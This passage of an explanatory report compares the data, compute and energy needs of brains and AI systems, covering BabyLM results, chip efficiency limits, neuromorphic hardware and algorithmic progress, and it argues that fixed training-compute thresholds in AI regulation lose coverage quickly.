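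The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly research competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models learn from roughly the number of words a child is exposed to, with limits of 10 million or 100 million words. The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 0.5. The best model in Bazin and colleagues' review, GPT-BERT, scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. Individual people score close to 0.9, and the pooled answers of 20 people score 0.96.

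That is close, but BLiMP is an easy test. Linguists who study how children learn grammar care most about constructions that children rarely hear and still get right. On a benchmark of such constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65, and its results on forming questions were hardly better than guessing. Training on 50 million words didn't help with questions. The models also process more words than the word limits suggest, because their developers train them on the same text up to ten times.

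The results of the 2025 competition suggest that a model can learn grammar from relatively little text but needs much more to learn about the world, which might be what the remaining trillions of words are for. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries did about as well on the grammar test BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But most entries scored only slightly above 0.5 on a test of everyday knowledge about the world.

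Researchers have tried to close the rest of the gap by making training more like childhood, with little success. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Putting simple sentences before hard ones hasn't helped consistently. Adding pictures hasn't either, possibly in part because of the image data the organisers supplied. Changes to the model's design or training objective have worked better, but progress is uneven. In the 100-million-word track in 2025, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the previous year's winning method reached 63.0. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the 2026 competition, which keeps the two word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

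A system can learn from little data and still use a lot of compute. One of the GPT-BERT models in the 2025 competition had 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. That took about 10^18 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s would do that much computation in about twenty minutes, and more than 100,000 times as much by the age of five. Most of a child's computation goes to seeing, moving and everything else the child does, but brains might still need so little data partly because they do so much computation on it.

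If so, a machine that used the same method could learn from a small dataset and still exceed a training-compute threshold. However, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training FLOP and scores in the competition's two text-only tracks, so its small-scale results don't support the idea.

### Did evolution do the training?

The main objection to these comparisons is that evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so childhood may be more like fine-tuning a trained model than training one from scratch. Linguists have argued about a version of this since the 1960s. Noam Chomsky held that children hear too little to work out grammar from examples alone, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Some researchers think language models have refuted this, because they learn grammar with no such constraints built in. Bazin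 and colleagues disagree, because models still need far more data than a child gets to learn grammar well. They add that this doesn't prove Chomsky right either.

Ajeya Cotra quantified the objection in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, which used several biological "anchors" to forecast when advanced AI might arrive. The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP. The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra assumed that all the animals alive at any one time, most of them tiny creatures such as worms, together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. Over a billion years, that comes to around 10^41 FLOP, or 10^14 times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%, and relied mostly on extrapolations from existing neural networks.

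If a developer had to repeat evolution's work, no one could build a brain-like learner on any budget. But the human genome is too small to hold much learned knowledge. Its 3 billion or so letters, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the synapses of an adult brain store at least 59 terabytes, nearly 80,000 times as much. Even a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter is more than 600 times the size of the genome. So evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained model's parameters. It must have passed on something more compact, such as a method of learning, a rough wiring plan and a set of drives.

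The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could store, but not how long evolution searched for it, and a short set of instructions can be very hard to find. People disagree about how hard the brain's instructions are to find. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that human intelligence depends on some finely tuned details, such as the brain's large-scale architecture. But in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he says he thinks a small team of programmers could get them right with some trial and error. Others expect machines to stay far less efficient than brains for a long time, because they think evolution built so much intricate machinery into the brain. Byrnes's view is a judgement that no team has yet confirmed by getting those details right.

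For a rule that counts training FLOP, though, the compute used in the search matters less than it first appears. The search would need to succeed only once, probably after many experiments, none of which need be large. Whoever found the recipe could then publish it, or someone could steal it, and the next developer would need only enough compute to train one learner. The evolution objection is a good reason to expect brain-like learning to arrive late, but a much weaker reason to expect that training such a system would take a lot of compute once someone knew how.

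### Seven orders of magnitude

Byrnes also compares the compute needed for learning with the compute needed for working afterwards. Turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as one year of the engineer's work, because the brain runs at about the same rate throughout. For AI, Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the ratio might be "several hundred million", meaning that the compute used to train a human-level model could run that many copies of it for a year. The brain's ratio is about seven orders of magnitude lower.

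Karnofsky's figure is for a future system, and Byrnes believes it is an extrapolation from language models. The models of 2026 suggest a smaller but still very large difference. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or 28,000 H100s running for a year. In Verma's tests, one H100 served 64 users of Qwen 3 32B at once. If a copy of Grok 4 needed no more hardware than each of those users did, its training compute could run 1.8 million copies for a year. A bigger model would need more hardware per copy, which would lower the ratio of training compute to running compute. On these numbers, the brain's ratio is at most five orders of magnitude lower.

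Some of the difference arises because a copy of a model that needs a sixty-fourth of an H100 uses far less compute per year than a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, which makes training look large by comparison. But training Grok 4 also took about 500 times the compute a brain uses in a lifetime, and low running compute doesn't explain that.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, has proposed an explanation based on scaling laws. According to the "Chinchilla" scaling law, developers who want the best model for a given amount of compute should increase its size and its training data together. If the same rule held for the brain, a brain as large as ours ought to learn for millions of years. Early humans died long before that, so evolution produced large brains with very little training. On this account, the brain is badly undertrained for its size, and its low ratio is a side effect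 of short lives.

Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the answer. The argument works only if the brain has an enormous memory, and Byrnes thinks its useful capacity is much smaller than a count of synapses implies. The argument also fits poorly with how people's skills level off with practice, since a badly undertrained learner should keep improving. And the Chinchilla law describes transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. There is little reason to expect it to apply to the cortex, which probably learns quite differently. Byrnes has no better explanation, beyond the remark that "different algorithms are different".

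If a machine could match the brain's ratio, training it would take little more hardware than running it. Byrnes even suggests that an ordinary gaming PC might be enough for both.

### One training run, millions of copies

Comparing one model with one person leaves out copying. A developer can train a model once and then copy the file, while every engineer has to learn the trade from the beginning. Training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, enough to run 58,000 brains for thirty years, or about 12,000 whole bodies at 100 watts. If the model can do the work of more people than that, its learning took less energy per worker. If it has 100 million users, to take a round number, training took 3.1 kilowatt-hours per user, which a brain uses in six and a half days.

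This reply works well for energy per person, much as batching does for the energy used to run a model, but it works less well when the copies need to learn different things. Olin-Ammentorp points out that a brain can use new information as soon as it arrives, while current models separate training from use. A million copies share what the original learned, but a copy that has to learn how a particular factory or laboratory works needs further training or a long set of instructions, and the energy and compute for that are not spread across the other copies.

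Copying a model also doesn't make its original training run any smaller. xAI's data centres had to use 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4 before there was a model to copy, and a legal threshold applies to the whole training run however many people use the result. Software that learned as efficiently as a brain would be just as easy to copy, but its training run would be far smaller. At 10^24 FLOP, it would take about 180 MWh on H100s at full speed, less than a thousandth of the electricity that Grok 4 needed.

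Byrnes is more pessimistic because trained models can be copied. Even if training stayed so expensive that only a few closely monitored companies could do it, the models would eventually leak onto the dark web. Many more people could then afford to fine-tune them, and Byrnes considers the risks of fine-tuning similar to those of training a new model.

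## How fast are chips closing the energy gap, and where does physics stop them?

Chip designers can narrow the energy gap by reducing the energy each operation uses, without learning anything about brains. Hardware efficiency doubles about every two years at the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). On Carlsmith's middle estimate, a brain does about 35 times as much computation per joule as an H100, and chips improving at that rate would close the gap in about 11 years. On the high estimate, the gap is about 3,500-fold and would take about 24 years to close. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would match the brain's efficiency in roughly 2033 on the middle estimate and 2046 on the high one.

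Both dates assume that the circuits themselves are improving by 40% a year and that physical limits won't stop them. The 40% rate is probably too high, and physical limits may end the improvement before a 3,500-fold gap could close.

### Better circuits or shorter numbers?

A chip can do more operations per second if each number has fewer bits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that specialised 16-bit circuits were on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and 8-bit circuits about 13 times as fast. Anyone whose model still works with shorter numbers can get this speedup. But according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, the common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little or no room to go lower.

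Efficiency improves more slowly when the number format stays the same. For 32-bit arithmetic, it doubled every three years on chips released since 2010, or 26% a year. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) summarises figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which show 8-bit arithmetic per watt rising 47% from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100) to Blackwell (the B200), and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin (the R200). Together, the two gains are a factor of 2.7 in about four years, or 28% a year, close to the 32-bit rate.

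By contrast, the R200's advertised peak performance per joule with 4-bit numbers is 13 to 18 times the H100's with 16-bit numbers. Most of the increase comes from using shorter numbers and from counting multiplications the chip skips.

Even the 83% is disputed. Sharma finds that Rubin does not clearly beat Blackwell in operations per joule, because each chip's power rose from about 1,000 watts to between 1,800 and 2,300. But Sharma's table lists the B200, a Blackwell chip, as ten times as efficient at 4 bits as at 16. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision doubles the speed, which would make it only four times as efficient. So Sharma's figure for Blackwell is probably too high, and Rubin's improvement is probably real.

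Nvidia claims much larger gains. Its *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* says Blackwell delivers up to 50 times as much inference per megawatt as Hopper on the DeepSeek-R1 model, and Rubin up to 10 times as much as Blackwell. These are a seller's best cases, but they don't necessarily contradict the SemiAnalysis figures, because they measure finished output, which also depends on number formats, memory and how well many chips can share one model.

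The speed at which chips can read from memory has risen nearly sevenfold in four years, from 3.3 terabytes a second for the H100 to 8 for the B200 and about 22 for the R200. The trend up to 2023 was a doubling every four years. But the R200 also draws far more power, so its memory speed per watt is only 2.0 to 2.6 times the H100's, about the same improvement as in 8-bit arithmetic.

The choice of trend matters more for the larger gap:

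| Trend | Gain per year | 35-fold gap closes | 3,500-fold gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI chips, Epoch AI's headline rate | 40% | 2033 | 2046 |
| Whole AI supercomputers | 34% | 2034 | 2050 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, H100 to Rubin | 28% | 2036 | 2055 |
| 32-bit arithmetic, 2010–2023 | 26% | 2037 | 2057 |

The supercomputer rate of 40% a year comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which attributes almost all of the gain to better chips. Epoch AI's 2026 overview repeats the 40% but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out to 29% a year. Its example of the B200, which does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from four years earlier, works out to about 32%. About 30% looks like a better guide to the future than 40%.

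### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings must gain what the computer lost, in the form of heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the smallest amount of heat this takes:

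E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so one joule could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

An H100 at its 16-bit peak uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, roughly 250 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. An operation erases more than one bit, so that ratio overstates the waste. A multiplication that discards both of its 16-bit inputs erases at most 32 bits, and the Landauer limit for 32 bits is about 9 × 10^-20 joules. The H100 uses nearly 8 million times that.

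Much of the excess comes from how CMOS, the standard technology for silicon chips, stores and changes bits. As Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, heat jostles the electrons in a circuit, so a bit stored with only the minimum energy would flip at random. Storing it reliably takes 10 to 100 times more energy, and a CMOS chip turns nearly all of that stored energy into heat whenever the bit changes.

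One operation also needs many switches. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and perhaps 30 of them switch during each multiplication. The multiplier's control circuitry can raise the number to thousands.

Charging the wires between transistors takes energy too, which Ho and colleagues give as:

E = C × L × N × V²

C is the wire's capacitance per unit length (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors shorten the wires, but the capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007. Lowering the voltage helps most, because halving it cuts the energy to a quarter. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues think 0.1 volts is the lowest practical value, because below that a transistor's "on" and "off" are too hard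 to tell apart.

Moving data farther takes more energy. In their figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes roughly 500 times as much energy as using it in one operation.

### What ordinary silicon has left

Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency CMOS could ever reach by repeatedly drawing each of these quantities from a plausible range and calculating the result. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

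If chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, they would use up a 207-fold improvement by about 2038, or by about 2044 at 28% a year. At either rate, they would close a 35-fold gap before then, but not a 3,500-fold gap.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, silicon has about a 14% chance of stopping short of a 35-fold improvement and about a 4% chance of exceeding 3,500-fold.

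But precision could change the answer. Carlsmith's high estimate for the brain comes to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, almost exactly the central estimate of the limit for 4-bit silicon. If the brain's operations have only about 4 bits of precision, as measurements of synapses suggest, ordinary chips might barely match even the highest estimate of brain efficiency in the earlier table. To do so, they would still need to become about 200 times as efficient as the R200's advertised peak.

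Real workloads will probably reach a limit sooner than the calculation suggests, because it mostly counts the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out the long ones to memory. But Ho and colleagues consider only conventional designs, excluding analog circuits, chips that calculate inside their memory, optical connections, and reversible computing, which would recover the energy stored in a bit instead of turning it into heat.

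### Is the brain near a limit too?

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about neuroscience and AI, thinks evolution has already achieved most of the efficiency possible for any computer built on conventional principles. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he disputes AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, a gap Yudkowsky thinks AI could eventually exploit.

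Cannell estimates that representing a bit reliably takes about 10^-19 joules, some 50 times the Landauer limit, and that sending it along a wire takes that much energy again for roughly every nanometre. The brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, carrying around 10 bits a second. Multiplying these figures gives about 1 watt for the brain's wiring.

Cannell then treats each synapse as a small analog multiplier, which represents a number as an amount of charge instead of a string of bits. Getting about 8 bits of precision from noisy charges takes around 100,000 of them, which uses 10^-15 joules per multiplication. At 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second, that adds 0.1 to 1 watt. The minimum power for a brain-like machine would then be 1 to 2 watts, only about one order of magnitude below the brain's 20 watts.

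If that is right, machines can match the brain's efficiency only when they too are close to the practical limits, near the end of Moore's law, the long trend of fitting ever more transistors on a chip. Cannell argues that chipmakers are already running out of ways to shrink circuits, while brains still have an advantage. Closing the rest of the gap would take hardware that copies the brain more directly, which Cannell doesn't expect to be very viable until Moore's law has mostly ended.

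The argument drew a lot of criticism from people who know the physics. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) points out that thermodynamics requires a computer to lose only the Landauer minimum, not all the energy that represents a bit, however reliable the bit is. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A machine can also multiply digitally instead of with noisy charges. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs a minimum of about 5 × 10^-20 joules, some 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure for a synapse.

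Cannell replied that the claim had always been about conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that this should be stated more consistently. The concession matters a lot for what physics allows, but less for what engineers will build in the next few decades. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind Carlsmith's report, published two conversations that illustrate this difference, with views that could both be right. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert says physicists mostly regard reversible computing as a non-starter, and presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's energy use.

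The model of wires has held up less well. It treats a wire as a row of nanometre-sized tiles, each of which copies a bit to the next. In a contest to check Cannell's work, reported in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Steven Byrnes objected that short wires don't behave like this. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole wire at almost the same time, so there is no chain of separate bits to copy.

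Another winner, who writes as spxtr, gave an ordinary coaxial cable as a counterexample. A 1-watt signal sent through 100 metres of this rigid cable loses 0.9 watts and could carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is around 0.05 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's minimum of about 10. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, ended up calling the tile model "likely invalid".

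The coaxial cable example shows that Cannell's minimum isn't a law of physics, but chips can't be wired with coaxial cable, so it doesn't show that chips will go below that minimum. However, the ranges that Ho and colleagues consider plausible for chip wires also extend below it. At today's 0.7 volts, their formula gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. At 0.1 volts it gives 2, or 0.2 with the lowest capacitance in their range.

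Cannell's forecast doesn't depend entirely on the tile model. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, chips match the brain's efficiency only five to eight years before they reach the central CMOS limit. That would be in the last decade of improvement for ordinary silicon, much as Cannell expects. The forecast fails on Carlsmith's low estimate, where the H100 is already slightly more efficient than the brain.

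A more practical objection is that energy efficiency may not matter much to whoever builds the first brain-like machine. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. A machine 100 times less efficient than a brain would draw 2 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. Cannell has accepted in discussion that energy would not tightly constrain early human-level AI. The argument bears mainly on how much hardware can improve after machines reach the brain's level, and much less on when they will reach it.

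### How brain-like chips save energy

"Neuromorphic" hardware once meant circuits that imitated particular parts of a nervous system. Fono, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable AI*, note that the word now covers many brain-inspired features, including low precision and calculation inside memory. Chips with this label can therefore save energy in quite different ways.

Some of them use spikes. In a simple spiking network, each artificial neuron keeps a running total, u, which it updates at every time step:

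u(t+1) = βu(t) + Σ w_j s_j(t+1) − θs(t+1)

The first term is what remains of the old total after some has leaked away (β is less than 1). The second adds up the incoming signals, where w_j is the strength of the connection from neuron j, and s_j is 1 if that neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise. When the total reaches the threshold θ, the neuron fires, so its own s becomes 1 and the last term subtracts θ.

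An ordinary network multiplies each weight w_j by a number that can take many values. In a spiking network, that number is always 0 or 1, so the chip either adds w_j or does nothing. If few neurons fire, it does nothing most of the time, which saves energy. The saving disappears if the hardware still checks every connection at every step, so neuromorphic chips are often event-driven, meaning that a circuit works only when a spike arrives.

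In-memory computing reduces the energy used to move data. One version stores each connection strength as the electrical conductance of a tiny device at the crossing of two wires. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each device equals the voltage times the conductance, so each device multiplies an input by a connection strength. The currents from all the devices in a column add together in a shared wire. A grid of a million devices can perform a million multiplications at once without moving the stored connection strengths.

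This is analog computing, and its weakness is noise. By Cannell's estimate, each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many charges, so going from 4 bits to 8 would multiply the energy by 256. The same change in a digital multiplier would take only about four times the energy. Converting the analog results back into digital numbers also takes energy. Cannell put most analog designs at around 10^-14 joules per operation, with precision below 8 bits. That is about 70 times more efficient than an H100 at 16 bits, but only four to six times more efficient than the R200's advertised 4-bit peak.

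Digital designs can also place memory beside the arithmetic, and they avoid analog noise. IBM's NorthPole, introduced in 2023, has no spikes or analog parts. It divides 224 megabytes of fast memory among 256 small cores, so the parameters never have to leave the chip. SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, puts 152 small general-purpose cores on each chip and can run both spiking and ordinary networks.

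Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, is one of the largest neuromorphic systems. It links 1,152 Loihi 2 chips to simulate up to 1.15 billion neurons at a maximum of 2,600 watts. A human brain has nearly 90 times as many neurons, and a system that size built the same way would draw about 230 kilowatts. Intel says Hala Point's neurons can run 20 times faster than the brain's, but that offsets only a small part of the gap in power use between such a system and the brain. On ordinary neural networks, Intel reports more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. This was well ahead of the H100, but the R200's advertised 4-bit peak is now slightly higher.

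### Calculated savings and measured ones

Researchers often calculate the energy a spiking network uses instead of measuring it. Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues (2026) do both in *NAVIR*. Their system recognises spoken commands to a robot by combining sound with lip reading, so that it works in a noisy factory. It runs on the Akida AKD1000, a commercial neuromorphic chip made by BrainChip.

For the calculation, they used a standard method that charges 3.7 picojoules for each multiplication in an ordinary network and 0.9 for each addition in a spiking one. If r is the share of neurons that fire, the saving is:

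3.7 / (0.9 × r)

In the lip-reading model, r was about 28%. The formula gives an energy saving of about 15-fold, and Delimpasis and colleagues report 13-fold. A factor of more than four in that saving comes from replacing multiplications with additions, based on energy-per-operation figures for a chip technology several generations old.

As they acknowledge, the method leaves out the energy used to read from memory. That energy can matter more than everything the method counts. Suppose both networks keep 4-bit parameters in main memory, where reading each one takes about 20 picojoules. If the spiking chip reads only the parameters its spikes need, a 15-fold saving shrinks to about four-fold. If it has to read all of them, the saving is less than 20%. It may also have to read the same parameters again at every time step. Researchers still use operation counts because they are easy to reproduce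 and don't require a chip.

The team then measured the real system with a power meter. They attached the Akida chip to a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and compared it with the same model running on the Raspberry Pi's own processor. Excluding the computer's idle power, lip reading took 0.0165 milliwatt-hours per inference on the Akida and 0.081 on the processor, a 4.9-fold saving. With idle power included, the saving falls to about 1.6-fold.

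For the full model with sound and video, the Akida used slightly more energy than the processor (0.089 milliwatt-hours against 0.087) and handled only 2.6 inputs a second, compared with the processor's 13.4. The software that fits a network onto the chip had split this model into many more pieces, and the chip had to switch between them.

The measurements also show that calculated energy use can be far from actual use. Based on the operation count, lip reading would take 0.3 millijoules for a whole sentence. The measured figure was about 59 millijoules for a single inference, nearly 190 times as much, though it included the host computer's extra work.

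The Akida used less than a hundredth of the energy of a laptop GPU on lip reading, but the GPU was running a different, unconverted version of the model. Earlier Akida results also depend on the baseline. Delimpasis and colleagues cite one test in which the chip used 99.5% less energy than an Nvidia GTX 1080 to recognise handwritten digits. The GTX 1080 is a gaming card from 2016, and the task is far too small to use its full capacity.

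The savings also came with lower accuracy. With speakers it hadn't seen before, the lip-reading model got 35% of words wrong, compared with 10–11% for the best conventional systems. Those systems rely on operations the Akida can't perform.

A chip from Peking University reportedly runs up to 478 times faster than an A100, but that is the best case, and the A100 dates from 2020. Calculating an energy saving from the speedup would also require knowing how much power both chips drew. A chip designed for one kind of calculation may also have no advantage on another.

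### Can such chips run a language model?

NorthPole has the strongest result on language models. In 2024, IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 of the chips, which together produced about 28,000 tokens a second while drawing 672 watts. Each user got a new token in under a thousandth of a second. IBM reported that NorthPole was about 73 times as energy-efficient as the GPU that came closest to it in speed.

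That comparison favours NorthPole, because a GPU that has to answer each user as fast as possible loses most of the benefit of batching. NorthPole used about 0.024 joules per token, or 0.008 joules per billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used about 0.009 joules per billion on an H100 with 64 users, and about 0.005 on a B200 handling up to 512 requests. The models and tests differ too much for a precise ranking, but a GPU serving many requests at once is clearly in the same range. NorthPole's advantage is in answering a few users quickly, which is also where GPUs compare worst with brains.

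Spiking hardware is further behind. In 2025, researchers adapted a language model to Loihi 2 and reported up to three times the speed and half the energy of similar models on a small Nvidia chip for portable devices. The model had 370 million parameters, a quarter as many as GPT-2 had in 2019. The Akida can't run today's language models, because it doesn't support attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate each word to the others.

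No neuromorphic system is known to have trained a competitive large language model. According to Epoch AI's overview, chips like Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium power every frontier AI product. SpikingBrain, a Chinese family of language models from 2025 with up to 76 billion parameters, uses spike-like signals, but its developers trained it on GPUs.

Spiking networks are hard to train because backpropagation relies on small changes having small effects. A small change to a spiking neuron's input usually has no effect on its output, but at the firing threshold the output jumps from 0 to 1. Researchers get around this by treating the jump as a smooth slope during training, or by training an ordinary network and then converting it to a spiking one. Either way, they usually train on conventional chips.

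Model size is a problem even for chips that only run trained models. IBM's NorthPole design requires the entire model to be held in fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits, so a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter would need more than 2,200 chips.

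## How fast is better software reducing the compute that AI needs?

Better software, unlike better chips, can reduce the number of operations (FLOP) needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Examples include new network designs, better training methods and cleaner data.

Algorithmic efficiency means the capability a system reaches for a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure it by fixing a level of performance and comparing the compute needed to reach it in different years. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. A developer can use a tenfold gain to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, or to train a model with the same compute that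 would previously have needed ten times as much.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The most familiar estimate is that better software cuts the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 3 each year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The study compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold. It covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Ho has since called this assumption "clearly false" in an Epoch AI newsletter, and accepts Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

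Most benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) become too easy within a year or two, which makes long trends hard to follow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. They modelled a model's score, S, as:

S = k ln F + b

In this formula, k is how much the score rises with training compute, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With the central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

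The result is fragile because k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models and appears in an exponent. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. The full range is 1 to 50.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got higher figures by measuring how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone has already reached. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of ability, fitted a line through those that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average that uses Scher's own weights.

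Only a handful of models define each line, so some of the slopes are implausible, including one that implies a 30,000-fold gain a year. Ho gives a more extreme example in the Epoch AI newsletter. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, the total would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

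The price of using AI models gives the same estimate for inference. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. They looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. That left about a 3-fold fall each year from better algorithms. This doesn't show that the compute needed for training has fallen at the same rate. A developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a smaller one on more data, which may save no training compute.

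Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to count. Scher's figure includes the help that new models get from older ones, as well as improvements from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. The 2024 study tried to measure progress in pretraining alone. For a regulator worried about a particular dangerous ability, how quickly others can catch up matters most, whatever the reason. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

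### What progress does to a threshold

If the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor of g every year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is:

t = log(C₀/C₁) / log g

The table applies this to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today:

| Gain per year | What the figure measures | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
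| 6× | Combined benchmark scores | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10× | All stages of training, best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 16× | Catching up, median | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60× | Catching up, weighted average | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The threshold in the American state laws is 10^26 FLOP. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, a brain performs roughly 10^24 FLOP in thirty years. If better software reduced the compute an AI needs from the first figure to the second, the cost of renting chips would fall 100-fold, even if chips got no cheaper.

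A fixed threshold can therefore stop covering an ability within months. Suppose the first model that could help someone make a biological weapon took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, another developer could train an equally capable model below the threshold after about three and a half months. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, that would take about seven and a half months.

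*The Closing Window* (2026), which cites the same range of 3- to 60-fold a year, describes two problems for regulators. They have to keep lowering the threshold, and dangerous training runs eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Regulators can manage the first problem if the law allows quick changes, but lowering the threshold doesn't help with the second.

These calculations assume that software improves at the same rate for small training runs as for large ones. That assumption may be wrong.

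### Do small training runs gain as much as large ones?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They measured each innovation's compute-equivalent gain, which is f if an old method needs compute C to reach a given level of performance and the new one needs C/f. Earlier studies mostly treated f as fixed for each innovation, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C.

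They began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. They took a small modern Transformer, swapped in older versions of parts such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the method of tracking word order, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

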